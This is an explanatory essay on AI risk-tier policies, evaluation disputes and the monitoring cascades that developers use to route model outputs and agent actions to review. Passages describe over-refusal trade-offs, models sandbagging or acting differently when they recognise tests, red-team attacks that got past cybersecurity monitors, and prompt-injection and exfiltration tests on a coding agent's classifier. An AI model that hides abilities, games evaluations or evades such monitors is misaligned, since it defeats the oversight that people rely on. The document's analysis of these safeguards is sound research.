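Under Anthropic's current policy, the research threshold is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the speed of progress. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the announcement concerns the company's overall progress.

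Anthropic must get an outside review of a report if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and its redactions stop readers from judging the risk themselves. On a literal reading, a forecast about future models does not trigger that requirement, because no existing model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic can still choose to get a review, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand one.

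A developer can also be more cautious than its policy requires. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security work could keep up. The company's old policy would have required a pause in some circumstances, but the current one mostly leaves that choice to the company.

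### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's first test for general-purpose models needs no judgement about what a model can do. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. A common rule of thumb estimates the total from a model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, and its tokens, the pieces of text it learns from:

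*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the upper tier. This is stricter than the Article 6(3) filter, because the provider has to persuade the Commission before the model can leave the tier.

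Computing power is easy to estimate before training is finished, and a provider can't lower it by describing the model differently. But it is only a rough guide to danger. According to OpenAI's framework, advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities without as much training as before, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. A provider could also stop training just short of it, much as the pollution scores in Massachusetts bunched below the cut-off. If someone notices such a model, the Commission can designate it as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

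The threshold also does little to separate the most dangerous models from the rest, because many models from the leading developers are likely to exceed it. Companies do that finer sorting themselves, with guidance from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Commission. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

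### Lighter duties for similar models

The code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Companies that follow the code normally have to get independent evaluators to assess a model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can skip this if they show, partly by comparing benchmark results, that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the code. They can also skip it if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

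A similarly safe model may also need less public reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies need not publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for such models. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the company checks every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. A model needs no update if it is similarly safe, if its abilities have not materially changed, or if OpenAI plans to replace it with a more capable model within a month.

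This saves evaluators from repeating months of work on a model that has barely changed, but it also makes a lot depend on the company's first comparison. If the benchmarks did not measure the ability that had improved, the company could wrongly judge a new model to be similar to an earlier one. The model could then miss its independent evaluation, and the public might never see a summary of its risks, so outsiders could lose two ways of discovering the mistake.

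## Disputed safety levels and unreliable tests

An AI developer has a conflict of interest when it decides which tier its own model belongs in, because it pays for the extra safeguards if the model moves up. The developer also writes the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. The contractors who scored chemical spills in Massachusetts had less control, because they did not write their own scoresheet.

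Developers can fairly reply that they know their own models best. They see unreleased versions and know how much computing power and work went into each one. They also publish reports and let some outsiders check their conclusions, which should make a self-serving classification harder to hide. A dispute over Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, in which an outsider got a close look, is a test of these arguments.

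### Is AI doubling Anthropic's pace?

Anthropic can meet this threshold by observing or expecting a doubling in the pace of progress, if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. A doubling that came entirely from extra staff or computers would not count. Anthropic can also meet the threshold by building a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, but it does not think it is close to doing that.

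In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR, the non-profit evaluator, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote there that a figure above two was plausible, but left that out of the public version.

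METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, which is below two, but nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models had not. METR therefore objected less to the tier than to how certain Anthropic had made it sound.

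METR also carried out a much larger study, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

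| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

These figures can't show whether Anthropic was above or below two. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain too. A developer that moved up a tier whenever it couldn't rule out having crossed a threshold would have moved up on this evidence, while one that waited for proof could have stayed at its current tier.

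The choice of baseline matters too. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace of progress both with the pace the company would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Suppose a company's models used to average 10 points a year on some index, gained 14 a year during their best stretch before AI helped much, and now gain 20. The current pace is twice the average but only about 1.4 times the best stretch. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused its speed-up in 2025, so people could reasonably disagree about which months belong in the baseline.

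Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's public report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. She also explains why doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Models improve through both more computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights these equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work done, so researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work.

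Cotra raises that to about ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. All of this depends on rough assumptions, but it helps in interpreting staff surveys. In the same model, researchers who work twice as fast improve their methods only about 1.4 times as fast.

### What outsiders could check

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk but not most of the reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors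 do the same. But METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which other researchers can't compare without seeing the evidence.

A government could see the evidence without publishing it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, but credits the company for allowing the study at all.

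Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale, first filed on 26 October, warned investors that the company might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November Anthropic added that it had already missed one. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it announced in the prospectus that it had met the threshold on expected progress, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

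Counting expected progress is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for the results would always raise its safeguards late. But expectations are harder to check than results. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it. Its redactions covered forecasts for future models.

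The developers' claim to know their models best holds up fairly well here, since outsiders had expected far less acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that one of them, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Yet Anthropic's better information did not always help it notice problems in time. It missed the acceleration, and it also disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It then had to raise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

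An outside review is limited by the access the company gives the reviewer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and they kept all their conclusions, but readers would not know about a review that a company had vetoed. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, most of the evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

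The eleven-week study was much better. Greater openness also seems possible at other companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR states that the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also put a model in the right tier and then dispute which safeguards the tier requires. OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

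The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards that the rating required. OpenAI's framework calls for protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the complaint was right, OpenAI had broken the law as well as its own policy, and could be fined millions of dollars.

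OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, did not find the same documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the wording before the release.

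OpenAI's interpretation of the rule's wording would be more convincing if it had appeared before there was a model that benefited from it. Still, OpenAI may have intended the narrower rule all along, and its reading isn't absurd, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything.

The evidence on autonomy is weaker. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and admits it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI treated the two uncertain abilities in opposite ways. It raised the model's risk level for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out the danger, but left off the extra protections because its tests had not demonstrated autonomy.

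California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have settled the matter since. Even a ruling against OpenAI would have limited effect, because SB 53 lets each company write its own framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the legal minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company could reduce its legal risk by making its next plan vaguer. In August 2026 OpenAI called on California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that strengthening it might help prevent a catastrophe but could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

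### Why tests understate what models can do

These disputes are harder to settle because the tests often fail, and the most common failures make a model look less capable than it is.

A test stops being informative once models get almost everything right. If one model scores 97 out of 100 and its successor scores 99, the successor might be slightly or vastly better, and the test has no harder questions to show which. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had reached this point by August 2026. LessWrong forum user wunan describes an Anthropic system card in which scores on every test of that kind were close to the maximum.

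Developers then have to rely more on judgement, including that of their own staff. In the system card that wunan describes, the median estimate among the model's heaviest users was that it doubled their output, and the average estimate was that it more than tripled it. wunan suspects these estimates are too high, citing METR research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found this evidence inadequate because the survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer can matter a lot in a small survey when the argument depends on nobody having said "yes". METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on other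 evidence, including its own tests of the model.

A test can also underestimate what a model can do. If a model solves a hard problem on 2% of its attempts, an evaluator who allows one attempt will almost always see it fail, but a user who makes 100 independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer will get one about 87% of the time. The gap in resources can be far larger. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their own models as outsiders do. An evaluator with ten working days and a modest budget may therefore be measuring a much weaker system than the one the company's researchers use every day.

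Outsiders can partly deal with this by asking how the developer tested the model, though they have to rely on the developer to answer honestly. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it answered what METR calls an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that the answers made the evaluators more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading.

The hardest problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, and then behave better than in ordinary use or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. An evaluator who ran 1,000 tests would see about two forbidden actions instead of twenty, and would estimate the rate at 0.2%. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around that estimate without correcting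 it.

Nobody knows how often this happens with current models. Anthropic argues in its August risk report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but it lists as a limitation that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without detection when told to do so, which means that a low score from a model like Astra isn't enough, without other evidence, to show that it lacks an ability. The finding doesn't show that Astra would underperform unprompted.

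Evaluators have had some success by reading a model's reasoning, the working notes it writes before it answers. In 2025, METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and found many cases of the model cheating. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The approach also depends on a model writing down its real reasons.

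Tests that are too easy or too short, and models that hold back, all push towards too low a tier. Some errors push towards too high a tier, as when a model has seen the answers during training. But a developer that treats its measurements as equally likely to be wrong in either direction will put too many models in too low a tier, even if it doesn't intend to.

### Competitor clauses and moving thresholds

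A model that belongs in a high tier may still get weaker safeguards if the policy makes an exception for competition. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

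OpenAI reasons that a careless competitor raises the danger for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If 80 out of 100 would-be attackers could get the same help from the competitor's model, strict safeguards at OpenAI would stop at most the other 20. This argument is sound for one company at one moment, but if every developer reasoned this way, each could settle for safeguards just stronger than those of the least careful developer, and all the conditions in OpenAI's clause would still hold. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the competitor's safeguards were comparable, while knowing much less about that company's models than about its own.

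Anthropic's policy includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because it fears that the least careful developers would then set the pace. Some commitments hold whatever competitors do. GovAI explains that Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, access controls and security measures, for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

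For automated research, Anthropic commits only to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims that it calls "ambitious but achievable". Its plans include recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both employees and AI systems. Under its May 2025 policy, by contrast, Anthropic had to have the required safeguards in place before it deployed a model past an existing threshold. When a higher tier requires less of a company, the company has less reason to avoid it. The lighter requirements may have made it easier for Anthropic to announce in November that it had met the research threshold, but they also mean the announcement restricted the company less.

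Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between September 2023 and February 2026, then four more by 8 July 2026. It revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May, in addition to its changes to the research threshold. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of these revisions that show which words changed.

Frequent edits are not suspicious in themselves, because Anthropic wrote its early thresholds before anyone had seen the models they were meant to cover, and some of the wording was bound to fit badly. But the latest change to the research threshold, the clarification about slowdowns elsewhere, took effect only a week before 15 July, and METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by then. The change probably made little difference in this case, because METR found that overall progress had sped up. A company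 that edits a threshold when a model is this close to it could remove most of the doubt by publishing its verdict under both the old and new wording.

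## How outputs and agent actions are routed to review

Developers still have to sort a model's outputs and actions after releasing it. A popular chatbot produces far more text than any staff could read, so developers usually build a cascade. A classifier that needs little compute screens everything, a stronger model checks what the classifier flags, and a person reviews the small remainder that still looks serious.

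### What happens at each stage

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the July 2025 safety report on a chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks, describes such a cascade for biology. Suppose a user asks for help with an experiment on a virus. OpenAI has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests of this kind, but it also runs a fast classifier that checks whether the text is about biology. The classifier doesn't assess danger, so a pupil's question about cell division goes on to the next stage along with a would-be attacker's.

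A slower reasoning model then sorts the text by how much it could help someone cause harm. It blocks help with making weapons, which has almost no legitimate use. It also blocks detailed help with altering, growing or spreading dangerous organisms, even though a vaccine laboratory might need the same advice. It allows general scientific information. The cascade checks the user's messages, the agent's exchanges with other services, and the final answer.

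OpenAI also looks at the whole account, because someone building a biological weapon would probably need help many times over weeks or months. Automated systems and biology experts review suspicious accounts, and in extreme cases OpenAI may tell the police.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a further check that runs while the model is still writing. Classifiers read the model's internal activity, and if it resembles the activity that precedes harmful text, the system holds back the rest of the answer until a separate check has decided whether to block it. With this addition, the cascade can respond in several ways:

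| Stage | What it can lead to |
|---|---|
| Fast topic classifier | The text goes through or gets a closer reading |
| Classifier on internal activity | The answer pauses until another check has read it |
| Reasoning model | The user sees the answer or a block |
| Account review | Stricter limits, an invitation to apply for vetted access, or a ban |
| Staff decision in extreme cases | A report to the police |

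Agents need other responses, because an action can do harm even if nobody reads the output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for actions the user did not ask for, such as deleting files or sending out private data. It can pause or end the conversation, and in some products the user then reads an explanation and decides whether to resume. The monitor runs in parallel with the agent, so harm may occur before it intervenes. Some requests reach Astra without a lasting conversation identifier, and for those the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the conversation.

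False alarms do more harm at each later stage. If the fast classifier mistakes a cookery question for biology, OpenAI wastes a little computing power. If the reasoning model raises a false alarm, a scientist is denied an answer, and if staff do, an innocent person could lose an account or get a visit from the police. Developers therefore tend to set early thresholds low and later ones high. OpenAI required its fast classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content in a test, and accepted extra false alarms to achieve this. It set a much stricter standard for telling the police.

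### Monitoring biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI tested the two stages of ChatGPT agent's cascade separately. On text that resembled ordinary traffic, the fast classifier flagged 96.0% of the biology content. On difficult cases that biology experts had labelled, the reasoning model flagged 83.8% of the dangerous ones. Sensitivities multiply when checks run in series, so the cascade as a whole would catch:

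*0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80*

About one dangerous case in five would get past the two stages if both rates held for the same cases, but they may not. The 96.0% covers all biology, and dangerous material could be easier or harder to recognise as biology than a question about cell division. The 83.8% comes from deliberately hard cases, including some that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the reasoning model should do better on blunt requests.

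The model's own refusals add protection. Without any monitor, the model responded safely to 87.9% of challenging prompts from biosafety experts. If the cascade caught 80% of the remaining 12.1%, users would receive unsafe answers to only 2.4% of the prompts. But the monitors may well miss the same prompts that get past the model's refusals. To make shared errors less likely, OpenAI trains its newer models' refusals separately from the classifiers.

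FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three weaknesses that could be used to get past some layers of defence but not all. According to OpenAI, FAR.AI warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which made that monitoring "a potential single point of failure if compromised". FAR.AI still thought the agent was harder to misuse for biology than other models it had tested in a similar way.

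OpenAI also tested the account reviews by running two days of traffic from its expert testers through the process. Every tester active on those days ended up in the queue for staff, who banned them all. These testers were trying hard to get dangerous material, so someone who asked a few careful questions a month would be a harder test.

About 26% of what the cascade's fast classifier flagged was not biology, and 35% of what its reasoning model flagged was harmless. In real traffic, false alarms probably make up a larger share of the reasoning model's flags, because dangerous requests are surely much rarer there than in the test.

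For the GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, OpenAI reported the sensitivity of the whole cascade:

| Subject | On the user's prompt | On the model's answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than the others, presumably because a flag on either the prompt or the answer counts as a catch. If so, the two checks often miss the same conversations. If checks with these rates missed cases independently, together they would miss 1.3% of the dangerous biology cases and 5.1% of the cybersecurity ones, but the cascade missed 5.2% and 19.4%. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer raised the share caught by less than one percentage point, possibly because defenders and attackers ask for similar things and need similar answers.

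An outside test gave a much lower figure for biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote its own set of requests and decided which ones a model should refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that family, refused 66.2% of them with its safeguards on, compared with the 94.8% that OpenAI's cascade caught in OpenAI's test. The two numbers measure different things, and SecureBio may draw the line between safe and dangerous in a different place. It also noted that the answers Sol gave varied in risk. The result is still a useful check because OpenAI did not choose the cases.

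Astra did better in September, refusing 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 1% for Sol. If 1,000 out of a million biology requests were dangerous, Astra would refuse 167 more dangerous requests than Sol and about 37,000 more harmless ones. That is roughly 220 additional harmless requests refused for each additional dangerous one, which seems worthwhile if refusing the dangerous request might prevent an epidemic, but not if the answer was in any textbook.

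Developers' test sets can overstate how well a cascade works because developers build them from what they already know. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built its test set from borderline cases in real traffic, conversations its investigators had found, and examples invented to fill the gaps. A kind of misuse that nobody at OpenAI has noticed or imagined can't appear in such a test. Anthropic has had this problem with its classifiers, one of which had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

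Fixed tests also don't capture how attackers adapt. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards over several rounds and in every round found attacks, often within hours, that worked across many different requests. The institute could see the monitor's reasoning, which a real attacker could not. OpenAI worked to block the reported attacks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

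OpenAI's tests contain many borderline cases, so the cascade probably catches a larger share of clumsy requests than the published figures suggest. People who make clumsy requests are also less likely to succeed in building a weapon.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Anthropic has measured both stages of a cascade on the same cases, which makes the multiplication more reliable. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that blocks or allows an agent's actions consists of a quick check and a careful one. Both use the same language model and read the same material. The quick check answers yes or no at once, with instructions to err towards blocking. The careful check works through its reasons before it answers, but only for actions that the quick check has flagged. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

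| Test set | Flagged by the quick check | Blocked after both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 52 dangerous actions from real sessions | 93.4% | 83% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send out private data | 98.2% | 94.3% |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |

The quick check flagged 93.4% of the real dangerous actions. The careful check removed 95% of the quick check's false alarms, but it also released about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the quick check had caught, so the two checks together caught about 83%.

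Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much a miss would cost. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. The careful check then prevents about 7,800 wrongful blocks for every extra dangerous action it lets through. After a wrongful block, the agent usually has to make one more attempt. If that attempt costs 10 cents, the careful check saves money as long as an extra miss costs less than about $780. A miss on a hobby website probably does, but for a company's customer database, the quick check alone could be cheaper, even if it annoyed users more.

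The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned the quick check on those same cases, which would tend to make the measured miss rate too low. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Even so, the classifier did worse on them than on the invented cases, and a developer that tested only on invented cases would have published a miss rate of under 6%.

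By August, Anthropic had tried auto mode on the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment with paid testers. Auto mode blocked 89.0% of them, while the testers had refused 13.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 it let through. The commands that auto mode's classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

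Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice makes sense if they are much more attentive than the testers were, which is quite likely when the changes affect their own database.

Other tests gave very different miss rates, so any single rate quoted for auto mode should be accompanied by the name of the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions, and auto mode missed 12% of them. The rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the projects it was protecting. Some of the attacks were ones Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from familiarity with the test. But in an outside stress test of 128 ambiguous scenarios, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode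 Replace Human Review?* Ambiguous cases are the hardest kind, and most real actions are not ambiguous.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 for harm, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports auto mode, though less strongly than an experiment would. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the sample leaves out any harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

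A separate classifier screens what the agent reads, such as web pages and files, and adds a warning if it finds what looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 attacks of this kind ten times each, and none succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded with auto mode off, so the result is only limited evidence that the classifier helps.

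### Moving a conversation to another model

Someone in distress still needs an answer, so blocking is a poor response. In September 2025 OpenAI began moving some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, from its fast model to a slower one that reasons before it replies. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between such models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the router chooses a model based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needs and what the user asks for. It learns from when users switch models, which answers they prefer and how often the answers are correct.

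Those signals are useful for finding difficult maths problems but could easily miss distress. A person in crisis may prefer a quick, agreeable reply to a more careful one, and is unlikely to look for a different model. Someone whose harmless chat goes to the slower model will notice the delay and may switch back. The router would then learn more from its false alarms than from its misses. OpenAI may use other signals for sensitive conversations, which would reduce the problem.

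OpenAI does not appear to have published how often the router misses a sensitive conversation or moves a harmless one. It has published scores for the models' answers. In the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, for example, the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 both scored 0.994 on a self-harm test that used images. These scores don't measure whether the router sends a conversation to the right model. Suppose the fast model handles 5% of sensitive conversations badly and the slower one 1%. If the router sends 70% of sensitive conversations to the slower model, users get a bad answer in 2.2% of them, more than twice the slower model's rate. A missed conversation still gets a reply from a model with safety training, so the router is not quite a single point of failure.

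Routing is hard because a single message often contains little evidence of risk. In OpenAI's tests of high-risk conversations about self-harm and violence, the danger typically becomes clear only from the whole conversation. OpenAI has since built a system that collects warning signs across a user's conversations and passes them to the model, and has tested Astra with it.

Developers can also route a request to a weaker model. When GPT-5.6's safeguards stop a request, the user can easily retry it on a less capable model. A false alarm therefore disrupts the user less, so OpenAI can set a lower threshold for blocking. OpenAI reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. With Astra, OpenAI can keep a suspicious account on the same model but make the model refuse more.

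### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a young resident of Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, over messages about violence. Human reviewers looked at the account, and OpenAI banned it. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026) that staff considered telling the police but decided that the messages did not warrant it. About a dozen employees debated whether to do so, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2026) cites. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in a mass shooting in the town.

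The automated classifier had worked, and the human reviewers had at least recognised that the account broke the rules, but OpenAI's threshold for the last step was too high for this case. Its policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" when they banned the account.

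A threshold like that works much better for a user who announces a plan than for one who writes about violence for weeks and never mentions a date. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, to allow for users who may be about to commit violence but don't discuss the target, means or timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would report it under the new criteria.

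OpenAI seems to have begun that change before the attack. O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February, 16 days after the shooting, describes work with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago". But a new threshold normally applies only to new cases. If staff had also applied it to accounts they had already banned, they might have reported this one in time. The letter doesn't mention a review of banned accounts.

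After the ban, the user opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after police had released the attacker's name, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. OpenAI's system for detecting people who return after a ban had missed it. Because OpenAI had banned the user without reporting them to anyone else, that system was the main remaining safeguard. O'Leary promised to strengthen it and to periodically reassess the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use to detect possible violence.

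A lower threshold for telling the police would also have drawbacks. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes how hard it is to protect the public without exposing individuals to corporate and government surveillance. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and some of them write crime novels, vent their anger or describe violent thoughts they want help with. OpenAI also argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

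The rule for when a review is worthwhile also applies to police visits. Suppose that a shooting does as much harm as 100,000 unnecessary visits, and that a visit to a future attacker prevents the attack one time in five. A report is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above one in 20,000, which is far below what most people would call credible and imminent. At that threshold, police would make 100,000 visits for each shooting they prevented.

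Those numbers are invented, and each visit would probably do more harm as visits became common. People who expected ChatGPT to report them might stop telling it about violent thoughts, or move to a service that monitors nothing. Police would also have less time for each report. These are good reasons not to report every violent message, but weaker reasons not to report an account that a dozen employees had found alarming enough to debate, because few accounts can reach that stage.

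OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", and has argued for a national threshold for when AI companies must report accounts to the police. A national rule would take the decision away from a company that has to weigh its users' trust against other people's safety. To set the threshold sensibly, the government would need to know how many accounts companies would report under each option. O'Leary's letter gives no figure for the old criteria or the new ones.

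## Whether a model can flag its own high-stakes outputs

A self-flag is an AI agent's own report that its work is high-stakes, whereas classifiers and reviewers judge that work from outside. The agent can raise the flag before it acts, and doing so takes almost no extra compute. A developer that could rely on self-flags would need fewer monitors and reviewers.

For a self-flag to catch a dangerous action, four premises have to hold:

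- the model knows what it is doing
- it recognises that the stakes are high
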